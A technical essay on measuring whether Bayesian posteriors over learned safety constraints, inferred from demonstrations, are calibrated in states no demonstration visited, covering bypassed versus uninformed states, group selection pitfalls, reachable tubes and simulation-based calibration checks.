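# Measuring the calibration of constraint posteriors in states that demonstrations never reached

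## What a constraint posterior says about states no demonstration reached

Constraint inference uses recordings of an agent's behaviour to work out which states or actions the agent treats as off limits. For example, warehouse workers may never cross a certain strip of floor because of an unwritten rule, and a robot sharing the building has to infer that rule from their movements. Bayesian methods give each state a probability of being forbidden, such as 0.94 or 0.2, instead of a yes or no. A planner can then weigh a shortcut against the risk of breaking a rule.

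Floor that the workers crossed is allowed, since they would not have stepped there otherwise. The probabilities matter on floor that nobody crossed, where the recordings contain no visits to check them against. If the method gives a few hundred of these cells a 0.2 probability of being forbidden, then about one in five should be forbidden if the method is calibrated. To judge whether that is true, we first need to know how the method arrived at 0.2.

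### The hidden constraint and the demonstrator

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each action in each state. A trajectory $\xi$ is a sequence of states and actions, and $R(\xi)$ is its total reward. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) adds a constraint $C$, a set of state-action pairs that the agent may not use, whatever their reward. Forbidding a state means forbidding every action in it and, when transitions are deterministic, every action that leads into it. The paper's example is a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed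 limit that the model doesn't include.

The observer knows the whole decision process, including the reward, except for $C$. This is a strong assumption, but it removes one source of ambiguity. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of reward and constraint account for the same behaviour. For example, someone who avoids a corridor may be banned from it or may simply dislike it. Fixing the reward settles this by assumption, but it doesn't determine which of several constraints is the true one.

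The observer also needs a model of how the demonstrator picks a trajectory, a demonstration being one recorded trajectory. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, in which the demonstrator favours high reward without always achieving the best. Among the trajectories that $C$ allows,

$$P(\xi \mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\ \text{allowed by}\ C} e^{R(\xi')},$$

and a trajectory that $C$ forbids has probability zero. A multiplier on the reward sets how strictly the demonstrator optimises, from random wandering at zero to perfect optimisation at infinity; here the reward absorbs it. The formula is exact only when moves have certain outcomes. For random outcomes later work replaces it with a version that models the choice at each step.

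For a set $D$ of $N$ independent demonstrations the probabilities multiply, so the likelihood is $\prod_{\xi \in D} e^{R(\xi)} / Z(C)^N$. The numerator depends only on the data and the known reward. The likelihood is zero if the constraint forbids anything a demonstrator did. Otherwise the constraint affects it only through $Z(C)$, and a smaller $Z(C)$ means a higher likelihood. Ruling out a high-reward trajectory removes a large term from the sum and shifts its probability to the remaining trajectories, including the recorded ones. Ruling out a trajectory that the demonstrator was very unlikely to choose removes a tiny term, so the likelihood barely changes.

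### Three routes

Suppose three routes lead from a start to a goal. The first passes through cell x and has weight $e^{R}=3$, the second is a detour through y with weight 1, and the third passes through z with weight 0.01. Cell y is known to be open, while x and z are each independently forbidden with prior probability 0.2. If neither is forbidden, the demonstrator takes the route through x about 75% of the time, the detour about 25%, and the route through z about once in 400 trips.

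All three demonstrations take the detour. Each one's likelihood has numerator 1, so their joint likelihood under each of the four possible constraints is $1/Z^3$.

| Forbidden cells | Prior | $Z$ | Likelihood $1/Z^3$ | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.64 | 4.01 | 0.0155 | 0.0099 | 0.048 |
| x only | 0.16 | 1.01 | 0.9706 | 0.1553 | 0.748 |
| z only | 0.16 | 4.00 | 0.0156 | 0.0025 | 0.012 |
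| x and z | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.0400 | 0.193 |

The products sum to 0.2077. Dividing each product by that sum gives the last column, the constraint posterior, which is the probability distribution over possible constraints given the demonstrations. The posterior probability that a state is forbidden is the total probability of the constraints that forbid it. This is (0.1553 + 0.0400)/0.2077 = 0.940 for x and (0.0025 + 0.0400)/0.2077 = 0.205 for z.

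Three demonstrations raised the probability that x is constrained from 0.2 to 0.94 and left the probability for z unchanged, even though they visited neither state.

A general formula lies behind the difference. Let $p$ be the probability that the demonstrator passes through state $s$ on a given trip when $s$ is open and the rest of the constraint stays as it is. Closing $s$ removes exactly the share $p$ of the total weight, so $Z$ shrinks by the factor $1-p$, and $N$ demonstrations that all avoid $s$ multiply the odds that it is forbidden by

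$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^{N}}.$$

For x, with z open, $p$ is 3/4.01, and three trips multiply the odds by about 63. For z, with x closed, $p$ is 0.01/1.01, and three trips multiply the odds by 1.03. When demonstrations have different starts and goals, each contributes its own factor of $1/(1-p)$, and the factors multiply.

### Bypassed and uninformed states

Cell x is a *bypassed state*, meaning an undemonstrated state on a route the demonstrator would probably have taken if allowed. The demonstrator's avoidance of x is therefore evidence of a constraint. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) use a stricter form of this reasoning in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*. They sample trajectories that do better on the task objective than the demonstrated one and treat all of them as unsafe, because a demonstrator free to use them would have done so. The maximum-entropy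 model allows that the demonstrator took the worse route by chance, so its posterior for x is 0.94 rather than 1.

Cell z is an *uninformed state*, an undemonstrated state about which the demonstrations provide almost no evidence, so its posterior stays near the prior. Scobee and Sastry encountered an example in a nine-by-nine grid world with 100 simulated demonstrations. One of the true constraints banned the diagonal move up and to the left. The agent was crossing from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and had almost no use for that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising and the algorithm did not identify the constraint.

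The two kinds of state differ by degree, and whether a state is uninformed depends on the data set, including the number of demonstrations. After 100 detours and nothing else, the posterior probability that z is constrained would be about 0.40. After 1,000, it would be above 0.999, because a demonstrator free to use z should have done so about ten times by then.

The posterior for an unvisited state can also be poorly informed because a ban on another state would explain the same demonstrations. Suppose the example has no z, and the first route runs through two consecutive cells, a and b, each forbidden with prior probability 0.2. After three detours, the probability that at least one of them is forbidden is 0.973, but the probability that a is forbidden is only 0.541, and the same holds for b. More demonstrations of the same trip would raise each cell's probability only towards 0.556, since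 a ban on either cell fully explains the detour. Something similar happened when Scobee and Sastry applied their method to 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method found the obstacle but marked only some of its cells as forbidden, because those constraints already made the remaining cells unlikely to be visited.

Demonstrations can show that a route is closed without showing where it is closed. Liu and colleagues call the inference problem ill-posed for this reason, and they draw three different constraints that each explain the same set of demonstrations.

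### From one best constraint to a posterior

Scobee and Sastry looked for the single constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. They note that if every set of state-action pairs is a candidate, the most likely constraint is always the one that forbids everything the demonstrator did not do, because no other constraint that allows the demonstrations gives a smaller $Z$. Similarly, in the table above, the constraint with the highest likelihood forbids both x and z, although there is practically no evidence against z. To avoid this problem, they added small constraints one at a time, starting with the one that explained the most, and stopped when the next one improved the fit too little. Their method produces a list of forbidden states but no measure of confidence in each.

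*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents a method that outputs the distribution itself. The method, Bayesian inverse constrained reinforcement learning (BICRL), had appeared earlier in a workshop poster, *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two other attempts, by Glazier and colleagues (2021) and Liu and colleagues (2023). BICRL is the plainest case of a posterior over sets of forbidden states, and the natural one to test.

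In the survey's account, a hypothesis in BICRL is a string of zeros and ones, one digit per state, together with a penalty for entering the forbidden states. The likelihood comes from the step-by-step version of the maximum-entropy model. A grid of 81 cells has about $2.4\times10^{24}$ such strings, too many to list, so the method samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The share of sampled strings in which a state is forbidden estimates the posterior probability that it is forbidden. Because the penalty is finite, a visit to a state counts against its being forbidden without ruling it out. This fits the three researchers' claim that the method can learn from demonstrators who make mistakes. They also want to use the posterior for active learning (choosing which demonstration to ask for next) and for planning that is robust to the remaining uncertainty, and they report recovering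 more accurate constraints than earlier methods did.

Both of those uses depend on the probabilities for states off the demonstrated routes, so the choice of prior matters. Liu and colleagues report that BICRL starts from an uninformative prior. If that means every set of states is equally likely to be the forbidden set, each state starts at 0.5 and stays there if the demonstrations give no information about it. That value is calibrated only in environments where half of such states are forbidden.

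### Calibration, and why an exact posterior has it on average

A posterior is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the states assigned a 0.2 probability of being forbidden are in fact forbidden. For any group of states, the *calibration gap* is the mean assigned probability minus the observed frequency. If a method assigns an average probability of 0.2 to 500 cells and 200 of them are forbidden, the gap is −0.2, and a planner using those probabilities would take twice the risk it had calculated.

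There is a sense in which Bayesian inference gets this for free. Draw a constraint $C$ from the prior, let the demonstrator model produce demonstrations $D$ under it, and compute the exact posterior from $D$ with the same prior and the same model. Write $F_s=1$ if $C$ forbids state $s$ and $F_s=0$ otherwise, and let $q_s(D)=P(F_s=1\mid D)$ be the posterior probability. Now pick a group of states $G(D)$ by any rule that looks at the demonstrations and never at $C$. By the law of total expectation,

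$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\in G(D)}F_s\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\in G(D)}\mathbb{E}[F_s\mid D]\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\in G(D)}q_s(D)\Big].$$

The first step holds because fixing $D$ also fixes the group, so the inner expectation can move inside the sum. The second holds because $\mathbb{E}[F_s\mid D]$ is $q_s(D)$ by definition. Therefore, the expected number of forbidden states in the group equals the expected sum of the stated probabilities. Dividing by the group's size preserves this equality because the size also depends only on $D$, so the calibration gap averages to zero over all worlds where the group is not empty.

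For the three routes, about 20,770 out of 100,000 worlds drawn from the prior produce three detours in three trips. Cell x is forbidden in about 19,530 of those worlds (94.0%) and cell z in about 4,250 (20.5%). These percentages are the posterior probabilities that each cell is forbidden.

Any rule for choosing the group works if it depends only on the model and the demonstrations $D$. The group can be all undemonstrated states, or only those with a posterior between 0.15 and 0.25, because the posterior is itself computed from $D$. It can also be the bypassed states, provided that the model and the demonstrations determine which states count as bypassed. The argument fails if the rule uses the true constraints. For example, among the cells inside the true obstacle, the frequency of forbidden cells is 1 by construction, so even a good posterior will look much too low there.

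A weaker form of this result is well known in statistics. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) states that averaging the exact posterior over data sets generated from the prior and the data model gives back the prior. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) traces this observation to Cook and colleagues in 2006. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) gives a version for intervals, in which a region with coverage probability $\alpha$ must contain the true value with probability $\alpha$, averaged over the data-generating process.

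The averaged identity is easy to satisfy on its own. A method that ignored the demonstrations and always gave every cell a 0.2 probability of being forbidden would satisfy it. But in the worlds with three detours, x is forbidden 94% of the time, and this method would still give it 0.2. Checking groups that depend on the data exposes this error, which groups fixed in advance may miss. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) notes that Geweke's 2004 method already allowed the tested quantities to depend on the data, although all of his examples depended only on the parameters.

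### One real environment

The calibration guarantee is an average over worlds, but an engineer usually has one building. In a building where neither x nor z is forbidden, three detours in a row still happen in about one of every 64 sets of three trips, and each time the posterior wrongly gives a probability of 0.94 that x is forbidden. The posterior is still right on average because such buildings seldom produce three detours in a row, while buildings where x is forbidden nearly always do. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bayesian workflow* that calibration is generally a property of the average over the prior and cannot be expected to hold for any one fixed value of the unknown.

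Averaging over thousands of cells in one building is not enough to measure calibration, because the true constraint often consists of a few connected pieces, and the cells in each piece are either all constrained or all free. If 50 cells that the demonstrations gave no information about all belong to one possible wall, which exists with probability 0.2, the exact posterior gives each cell a probability of 0.2, but the observed frequency will be either 0 or 1. Neither outcome shows a fault in the posterior, because the 50 cells amount to a single observation.

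The guarantee also requires that the worlds come from the posterior's own prior and demonstrator model. Talts and colleagues note that agreement under the assumed model does not show that the model is rich enough to capture the truth, and Gelman and colleagues say much the same about inference that does well on data simulated from its own model. Misspecification, a mismatch between those assumptions and the process that really produced the constraints and demonstrations, removes the guarantee and affects the two kinds of state differently. The 0.94 for x depends mostly on the demonstrator model, especially its assumption that a free demonstrator prefers x to the detour by three to one. The 0.205 for z comes almost entirely from the prior, so if real buildings forbid 40% of cells like z, even thirty more detours will do little to correct it.

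## Choosing the states, the event and the population to test

A calibration gap is the difference between a mean probability and a frequency, and both numbers depend on what the tester counts. The tester must decide which states to include, what makes a state forbidden, which worlds or tasks supply the cases, and whether a case is one state or a whole path. The tester should make these choices before anyone looks at the true constraint, because a choice made afterwards can create or hide a gap.

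### Which states to include

The simplest rule is to include every state with zero visits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to pick candidate constraints, so its algorithm forbids only states that no expert entered. In a six-by-six grid with 20 demonstrations, the algorithm found the water tiles that were off limits, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that the experts had never visited. A test on all zero-visit states would catch these errors.

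The rule pools bypassed states with uninformed ones, which can hide errors in both. If a method overstates the probability by 0.2 in 50 bypassed states and understates it by 0.2 in 50 uninformed states, the pooled gap is zero.

A zero visit count also does little to distinguish states in a continuous space, where a recorded path has no width and almost every state is unvisited. There the tester can group states by distance from the nearest demonstration. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, trained a constraint function on 150 trajectories of a simulated robot passing a round obstacle. The function classified the obstacle as violating the constraint, but also the open space further out, where there were no demonstrations. Scoring each distance band separately would reveal this pattern, which an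 average over all states could hide.

But distance from the demonstrations is only a rough guide to how much evidence they provide about a state. They can pass right beside an alcove off a busy corridor and provide little evidence about it. If everyone walks around the middle of a large hall, their routes are evidence about it even though it is far from them. Physical distance can also be the wrong measure. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) describes each move in a grid by its position, direction and cell colour, and its method can learn a penalty for a colour. If demonstrators often cross green cells, they provide evidence about a green cell in a far corner. For a method like this, the tester should measure distance in the features that the constraint uses.

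A more direct approach is to group states by how far the posterior moved from the prior. With prior probability $\pi_s$ and posterior probability $q_s$, the movement in log-odds is

$$m_s=\log\frac{q_s}{1-q_s}-\log\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}.$$

In the three-route example, $m_s$ is about 4.1 for x and 0.03 for z. Shah and colleagues describe the same contrast between unvisited states on optimal paths and unvisited states at the periphery. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, look for evidence in similar places. They use a learned model of a robot's dynamics to generate trajectories that are near the demonstrations but would earn more reward, and treat these as examples of what the constraint forbids.

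Because $m_s$ comes from the posterior under test, two methods will sort the same states into different groups, which makes them hard to compare. A faulty sampler that never leaves the prior will also put every state in the "unmoved" group. An alternative that doesn't depend on the method is the number of visits the demonstrator model would predict if there were no unknown constraint. Over three trips, this is about 2.2 for x and 0.0075 for z. A sensible default is to take all zero-visit states and split them by predicted visits, adding distance bands if the space is continuous.

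### Why the true constraint must not define the groups

The calibration guarantee for an exact posterior fails once the true constraint influences the choice of group. Suppose an exact posterior gives each of 1,000 cells a probability of 0.2 of being forbidden, and 200 of them are. A tester keeps only the cells in or next to a true wall, which leaves the 200 forbidden cells and 200 free neighbours. The forbidden frequency in this group is 0.5, so the exact posterior shows a gap of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A method that gave every cell 0.5 would appear perfectly calibrated on this group, although it overstates the risk across all 1,000 cells.

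Forecasters know that testing only on extreme outcomes can make a bad forecast look better than a good one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and random noise. The good forecast used the signal exactly, and a deliberately bad one added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the good forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the bad one 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the good forecast's error was 1.35 and the bad one's was 1.16.

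Grouping by the forecast avoids the problem. Lerch and colleagues call a forecast auto-calibrated if outcomes, given the forecast, follow the forecast distribution. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is ordinary calibration. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that even separating forecasts by outcome biases their evaluation. A tester can still compare the mean posterior in forbidden and free cells to see whether the method distinguishes them, but that comparison doesn't measure calibration.

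Some data cleaning has the same effect without looking like selection. For example, a tester might score only the cells that an agent could reach without breaking the true constraint. This removes every forbidden cell, so their observed frequency is zero whatever the posterior was.

### Failure, or failure that is now unavoidable

A car that has hit a tree has failed, and a car five metres from the tree and heading for it at 100 km/h will hit it whatever the driver does. Control theorists call the states where failure has already happened the *failure set*, $\mathcal F$. The *backward reachable tube*, $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$, contains those states and every other state from which no way of controlling the system is sure to keep it out of $\mathcal F$ forever under the worst disturbance the model allows. A tester could reasonably define "forbidden" as either set.

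*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that demonstrations reveal the tube. It first shows that an expert who must avoid $\mathcal F$ has the same best policies as one who must avoid $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$, so we can't tell from the expert's behaviour which set they had to avoid. A policy that never fails can't enter the tube, since failure would follow, and a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set inside it.

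Qadri and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised learner that compares the states visited by the expert with those visited by an unconstrained agent. Both agents act with some randomness. The unconstrained agent visits every state with positive probability, while the expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The best classifier scores each state by the log of the ratio between the two visiting rates, which is infinite inside the tube and finite elsewhere. The weak point is the assumption that the expert covers all of the safe region. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee in practice, though demonstrations of many tasks help.

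The first step of the argument also holds for the maximum-entropy likelihood. If recordings run long enough for a trajectory that enters the tube to reach failure, forbidding $\mathcal F$ and forbidding $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$ rule out the same trajectories. Both hypotheses then have the same $Z$ and the same likelihood, so the demonstrations don't change their relative odds from the prior.

Scoring a method that learns the tube against the failure set produces a false gap. Suppose a car needs three cells to stop and is approaching a wall that fills one cell and exists with probability 0.9. The method correctly assigns 0.9 to the wall cell and to each of the three full-speed states just before it. In 100 such worlds, this makes 400 cases. Failure is unavoidable in 360 of them (90%), but only 90 (22.5%) are failures in themselves, so the gap is zero against the tube and +0.675 against the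 failure set. This error always makes the probabilities look too high, because the tube contains the failure set. Lowering them to close the gap would make the planner treat full speed just before the wall as safe.

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with a round obstacle and about 200 start-and-goal tasks. They compared an agile version of the car with one that had less than half the range of control over speed and turning. The less agile car had a larger tube, and for each car the learned constraint resembled the tube they computed separately. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space with few demonstrations. The experiment covers only one simulated system with three state variables, so support for the idea comes mainly from the theoretical argument.

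The two sets coincide when the agent can stop or turn away at once. Yang and Sibai's robot could stop anywhere, so its tube was just the obstacle, but in their pendulum experiment the learned constraint also marked states that led to failure. In a grid world where the agent can always stay put, no failure is unavoidable outside the forbidden cells, so a tester can easily overlook the distinction. If every move can slip at random, as in Glazier and colleagues' grids, the worst-case tube may cover the whole grid. The tester then needs a probabilistic event, such as a failure risk above 1% within 50 steps under the best policy.

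The stated probability has to refer to the event the tester chose. If the posterior is over failure sets, the share of samples that forbid a state gives the probability that the state is itself a failure. To get the probability of unavoidable failure, the tester can compute the tube for each sampled constraint and take the share of tubes that contain the state. The labels should use the demonstrator's dynamics, because those dynamics shaped the demonstrations. According to Qadri and colleagues, a constraint learned from a sluggish car makes an agile one too cautious. A tester who wants to know whether the constraint suits the agile car should report that separately, as a test of transfer.

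### Soft constraints

Some constraints limit the average cost of trajectories instead of forbidding particular states. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a limit of three units of energy. As a hard constraint, the limit applies to every trajectory. As a soft constraint in the paper's sense, it applies to the average, so single trajectories may exceed it. The method being tested then predicts an expected cost, and if it is calibrated, its 90% intervals contain the true expected cost in about 90% of worlds. Multiplying the cost function and the limit by the same positive number leaves the constraint unchanged, so the tester has to fix the limit before comparing costs.

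Glazier and colleagues use "soft" differently, for a penalty on each move. They convert a learned penalty $r$ into a probability of being constrained, $\mathrm{sigmoid}((r-\sigma)/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ pools the standard deviations of the original and learned rewards. A move with a learned penalty of zero gets $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-1)$, about 0.27, however strong the evidence that it is unconstrained. These probabilities are rescaled penalties, so there is no reason to expect them to match frequencies. In their evaluation, they compare them with the values the same formula gives for the true penalties, which is a fair test of the penalties but not of calibration.

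For other rules, people disagree about what counts as a violation. Yang and Sibai mention that tailgating is difficult to define formally. If three out of ten drivers would call a following distance tailgating, the target is 0.3. The tester can ask one randomly chosen driver about each state and treat the answer as the outcome, so the event is yes-or-no again. However, the tester needs several answers per state to distinguish a method that is unsure about a rule everyone shares from one that is sure 30% of drivers would object.

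### The population behind the frequency

A hard constraint either forbids a particular cell in a particular building or does not, so the frequency for that cell alone is 0 or 1. Checking whether a stated probability of 0.2 is calibrated therefore requires a population of cases.

One option is to generate many random worlds, each with a new constraint and new demonstrations. This comes closest to the conditions under which an exact posterior is calibrated, and it gives as many independent cases as the available computing power allows. But the result applies only to worlds like those the generator produces. For hard constraints, Glazier and colleagues used one fixed grid and ten sets of 100 demonstrations. This shows how much the inference varies between sets, but the same cells are forbidden in all ten runs. For soft constraints, they used random grids of 81 cells with six constrained states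 in each. The base rate is therefore about 7%, so a posterior that stayed at 0.5 for states the demonstrations gave no information about would be badly miscalibrated.

A test also can't expose a miscalibrated belief if it draws the true constraints from that belief. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, evaluated a planner for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose payload weight and obstacles were uncertain. The planner's belief was uniform over the constraints consistent with the demonstration, and they drew the true constraints from the same distribution. Their planner averaged 0.54 violations, against 1.30 and 9.10 for two alternatives. This is a reasonable way to compare planners, but it makes the belief correct by construction.

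Another option is to count the cells of one world. This suits an engineer who has to approve a robot for one building, and it requires no assumption about how buildings vary. But neighbouring cells may belong to the same wall and amount to one observation. The count also weights each region by its floor area, so a large storage yard that no robot will ever cross can dominate the result.

The third option is to count the states that a planner would enter when it uses the posterior on new tasks. These are the states where errors do harm, and they are not a random sample. For example, if 200 of 1,000 cells are forbidden, a method's noise might give 500 of the cells a probability of 0.1 and the other 500 a probability of 0.3, regardless of which are forbidden. The mean probability across all the cells is then 0.2, so the gap between it and the fraction forbidden is zero. But the planner prefers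 the cells marked 0.1, and a fifth of those are forbidden, so it takes twice the risk it calculated. An exact posterior doesn't have this problem, because the planner's choices depend only on the demonstrations and the task.

The tester should score all the states on the planned path, including any that the robot never reached. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 plans of 20 cells each, the posterior gives every cell a 0.05 probability of being forbidden, and the cells of a plan are either all forbidden or all free. If the posterior is calibrated, 50 plans are entirely forbidden, so 1,000 of the 20,000 planned cells are forbidden, which matches the predicted 5%. But if the robot stops at its first violation, it enters only 50 forbidden cells and 19,000 free ones, and the frequency among entered cells is 0.26%. Scoring only those cells would make the posterior look about twenty times too cautious,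 because the true constraint affects which cells are counted.

These populations can be combined. To test whether a posterior is fit for planning, the most useful population is usually the planned states from many random worlds, because the worlds provide independent cases and the planner selects the states that matter.

### Single states or whole paths

A planner often needs the risk of a whole path, which calibrated single-state probabilities don't determine. Suppose a path crosses 20 undemonstrated cells, each with a calibrated probability of 0.05 of being forbidden. If the cells are independent, the chance that at least one is forbidden is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. If all 20 belong to one possible wall, so that they are either all forbidden or all allowed, the chance is 0.05. If exactly one of the 20 is forbidden, and each is equally likely to be the one, the chance is 1.

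Assuming independence therefore overstates the path risk when the cells share an obstacle and understates it when the demonstrations show that a route is closed but not where. For cells a and b in the earlier example, it would give a path risk of 0.789 instead of 0.973.

The full posterior contains information that the single-state probabilities do not contain. The path risk is the share of constraints sampled from it that forbid at least one state on the path. Chou and colleagues likewise define the safety of a path as the total belief in the constraints that the path satisfies, and they look for paths whose safety is at least $1-\varepsilon$ for a chosen risk $\varepsilon$.

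To test path calibration, the tester collects paths without looking at the true constraint, then compares their mean stated risk with the share that break the constraint. If the paths come from one policy, that share is the policy's violation rate. The violation rate alone doesn't measure calibration, since a policy can be safe because its planner was far too cautious.

Path calibration doesn't guarantee single-state calibration either. A method might place a 5% risk in the first cell of a path when the risk is in the last. The path risk would be correct, but a planner that used the single-state probabilities to choose a detour would avoid the wrong cell.

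Which test matters more depends on what the planner computes. The expected number of forbidden cells on a path is the sum of each cell's probability of being forbidden, even when the cells are dependent. In the 20-cell example, it is 1 in all three cases. A planner that minimises the expected number of violations can therefore use calibrated single-state probabilities, but one that limits the chance of any violation needs calibrated path risks. The first planner's choice of path must also not introduce the selection error described above.

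## Testing against synthetic constraints

A tester who generates the constraint knows which states it forbids, including those that no demonstration visits. Such a constraint is called a *synthetic ground truth*. The tester can measure calibration by generating as many worlds as computing time allows and comparing the posterior probabilities with the truth in each.

### The procedure

1. Fix the grid, the possible moves, the known reward, the tasks (pairs of a start and a goal) and the number of demonstrations per task. Write down the prior over constraints and the demonstrator model.
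2. Draw a constraint $C$ from the prior.
3. Simulate demonstrations under $C$. With the maximum-entropy model and certain outcomes, the simulated demonstrator picks each move with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward of the move}}$ times the total weight of all allowed ways to continue after it.
4. Give the demonstrations to the inference program, without $C$, and store the constraints that it samples from its posterior.
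5. For every undemonstrated state, record the share of samples that forbid it, and a 1 or 0 for whether $C$ forbids it. Record the world's number as well, and whatever the tester will use to group states, such as predicted visits.
6. Go back to step 2 and repeat for many worlds.
7. In each group, subtract the frequency of forbidden states from the mean stated probability.

Step 1 has to come before step 2. Suppose the tester draws a constraint on an 81-cell grid and then picks a start for each of 100 demonstrations at random from the free cells. The starts then carry information about the constraint. Each start has probability 1/75 if six cells are forbidden and 1/74 if a seventh is forbidden too. Over 100 demonstrations, this favours the seven-cell constraint by a factor of $(75/74)^{100}$, about 3.8. An inference program that ignores this factor will look miscalibrated even if it has no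 other fault.

It is safer to fix the tasks first and skip any world where a task has no allowed route. The decision to skip a world depends only on whether demonstrations exist, so an exact posterior stays calibrated on the remaining worlds.

The prior can also make the test unrealistic. If it forbids each cell with probability 0.5, as an uninformative prior may, a typical draw blocks about half the floor. On a large grid with moves in four directions, a distant start and goal are then rarely connected. The worlds that still have a route have a short or winding one and look nothing like a warehouse. When realistic data are easy to recognise but a realistic prior is hard to write down, *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* suggests keeping only the simulations whose data look plausible. For instance, a tester could keep only the worlds in which the demonstrations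 cross the whole grid. This again selects on the demonstrations and not on the constraint.

### From ranks to yes/no answers

Statisticians check Bayesian software with nearly the same procedure, called *simulation-based calibration*. In an early version by Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), as Talts and colleagues describe it, the tester draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data, computes the posterior and records the fraction of the posterior that lies below the drawn value. If the posterior is exact, this fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over many repetitions. With a finite number of posterior samples the fraction is only approximate, and when Talts and colleagues applied the check to a correct linear regression, it wrongly indicated serious problems.

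They replaced the fraction with a rank, the number of posterior samples below the true value. Given the data, the true value and the samples are all draws from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to land in any position among them. With 99 samples there are 100 positions, each with a 1% chance. A histogram of ranks that piles up at both ends means the posterior is too narrow, one that bulges in the middle means it is too wide, and a slope means it is biased. In one of their experiments, the true values had a standard deviation of 10, but the fitted model's prior had a standard deviation of only 1. The ranks piled up at both ends over 10,000 simulations, although the computation was correct.

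A state is either forbidden or free, so most samples tie with the truth and the plain rank isn't uniform even for an exact posterior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* fixes this by placing the truth at random among the samples it ties with. Suppose there are many samples and 20% of them forbid a state. If the state is free, its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lower 80% of the range, and if it is forbidden, anywhere in the upper 20%. Now take all the states that a fraction $q$ of samples forbid, which is their stated probability, and let $f$ be the fraction of these states that are actually forbidden. With ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1, their histogram has height $(1-f)/(1-q)$ below the point $1-q$ and $f/q$ above it. The heights match only when $f=q$. If 40% of the states with stated probability 0.2 are forbidden, the heights are 0.75 and 2.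 States with other stated probabilities have their steps at other points, so the steps can't cancel, and the ranks are uniform exactly when the probabilities are calibrated.

The tester can compare probabilities with frequencies instead of using ranks. Statisticians do this when the unknown is which of two models produced the data. *bayes factor*, a guide to the SBC software package, draws the model at random, simulates data from it and checks whether a model given a 75% probability is the true one 75% of the time. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) compares the stated probability in each simulation with the true value, 0 or 1, and repeats the comparison on the simulations in which the software issued a warning. The second comparison is worth copying because it shows whether the sampler's probabilities are also wrong in the worlds where it reports problems.

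Ranks still have the advantage of working with any number of independent posterior samples. A probability estimated from samples is noisy, and the package's manual, *Package 'SBC'*, notes that samples cannot give the exact value. This noise matters when the tester groups states by the estimate. Suppose the exact probability is 0.2 in every cell and the program draws 25 samples per world. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 0.08, and some cells get 0.32 or more by chance. Only a fifth of those cells are forbidden, so the group shows a gap of at least 0.12 even though the posterior is exact. To avoid this, the tester can use half the samples to assign states to groups and the other half to compute the mean probability.

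A Markov chain sampler that flips one cell at a time produces long runs of nearly identical constraints. Talts and colleagues show that such runs push ranks to the extremes, which makes a well-calibrated posterior look too narrow. They advise estimating the chain's effective sample size and thinning the chain to that many samples.

### Errors that a check of single states misses

Simulation-based calibration can catch the method from the first section, which ignores the demonstrations and reports the prior, if the tested quantity involves the data. Modrák and his co-authors showed this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, although many researchers had believed it was impossible. They recommend the likelihood of the data as a general-purpose choice. In a small model with two unknowns and three observations, they tested a posterior equal to the prior. The ranks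 of the unknowns looked fine, but the ranks of the likelihood showed large errors after a few simulations.

For constraint inference this quantity is easy to compute. When all demonstrations share one task, every constraint that allows them has a likelihood proportional to $1/Z^N$, so ranking constraints by likelihood means ranking them by $Z$. The tester computes $Z$ for the true constraint and each sampled one, then records the true one's rank. In worlds where the three-route example produces three detours, a sampler that ignored the detours would return constraints with $Z$ of 4 or more 80% of the time, but the true constraint has $Z$ close to 1 in 94% of those worlds.

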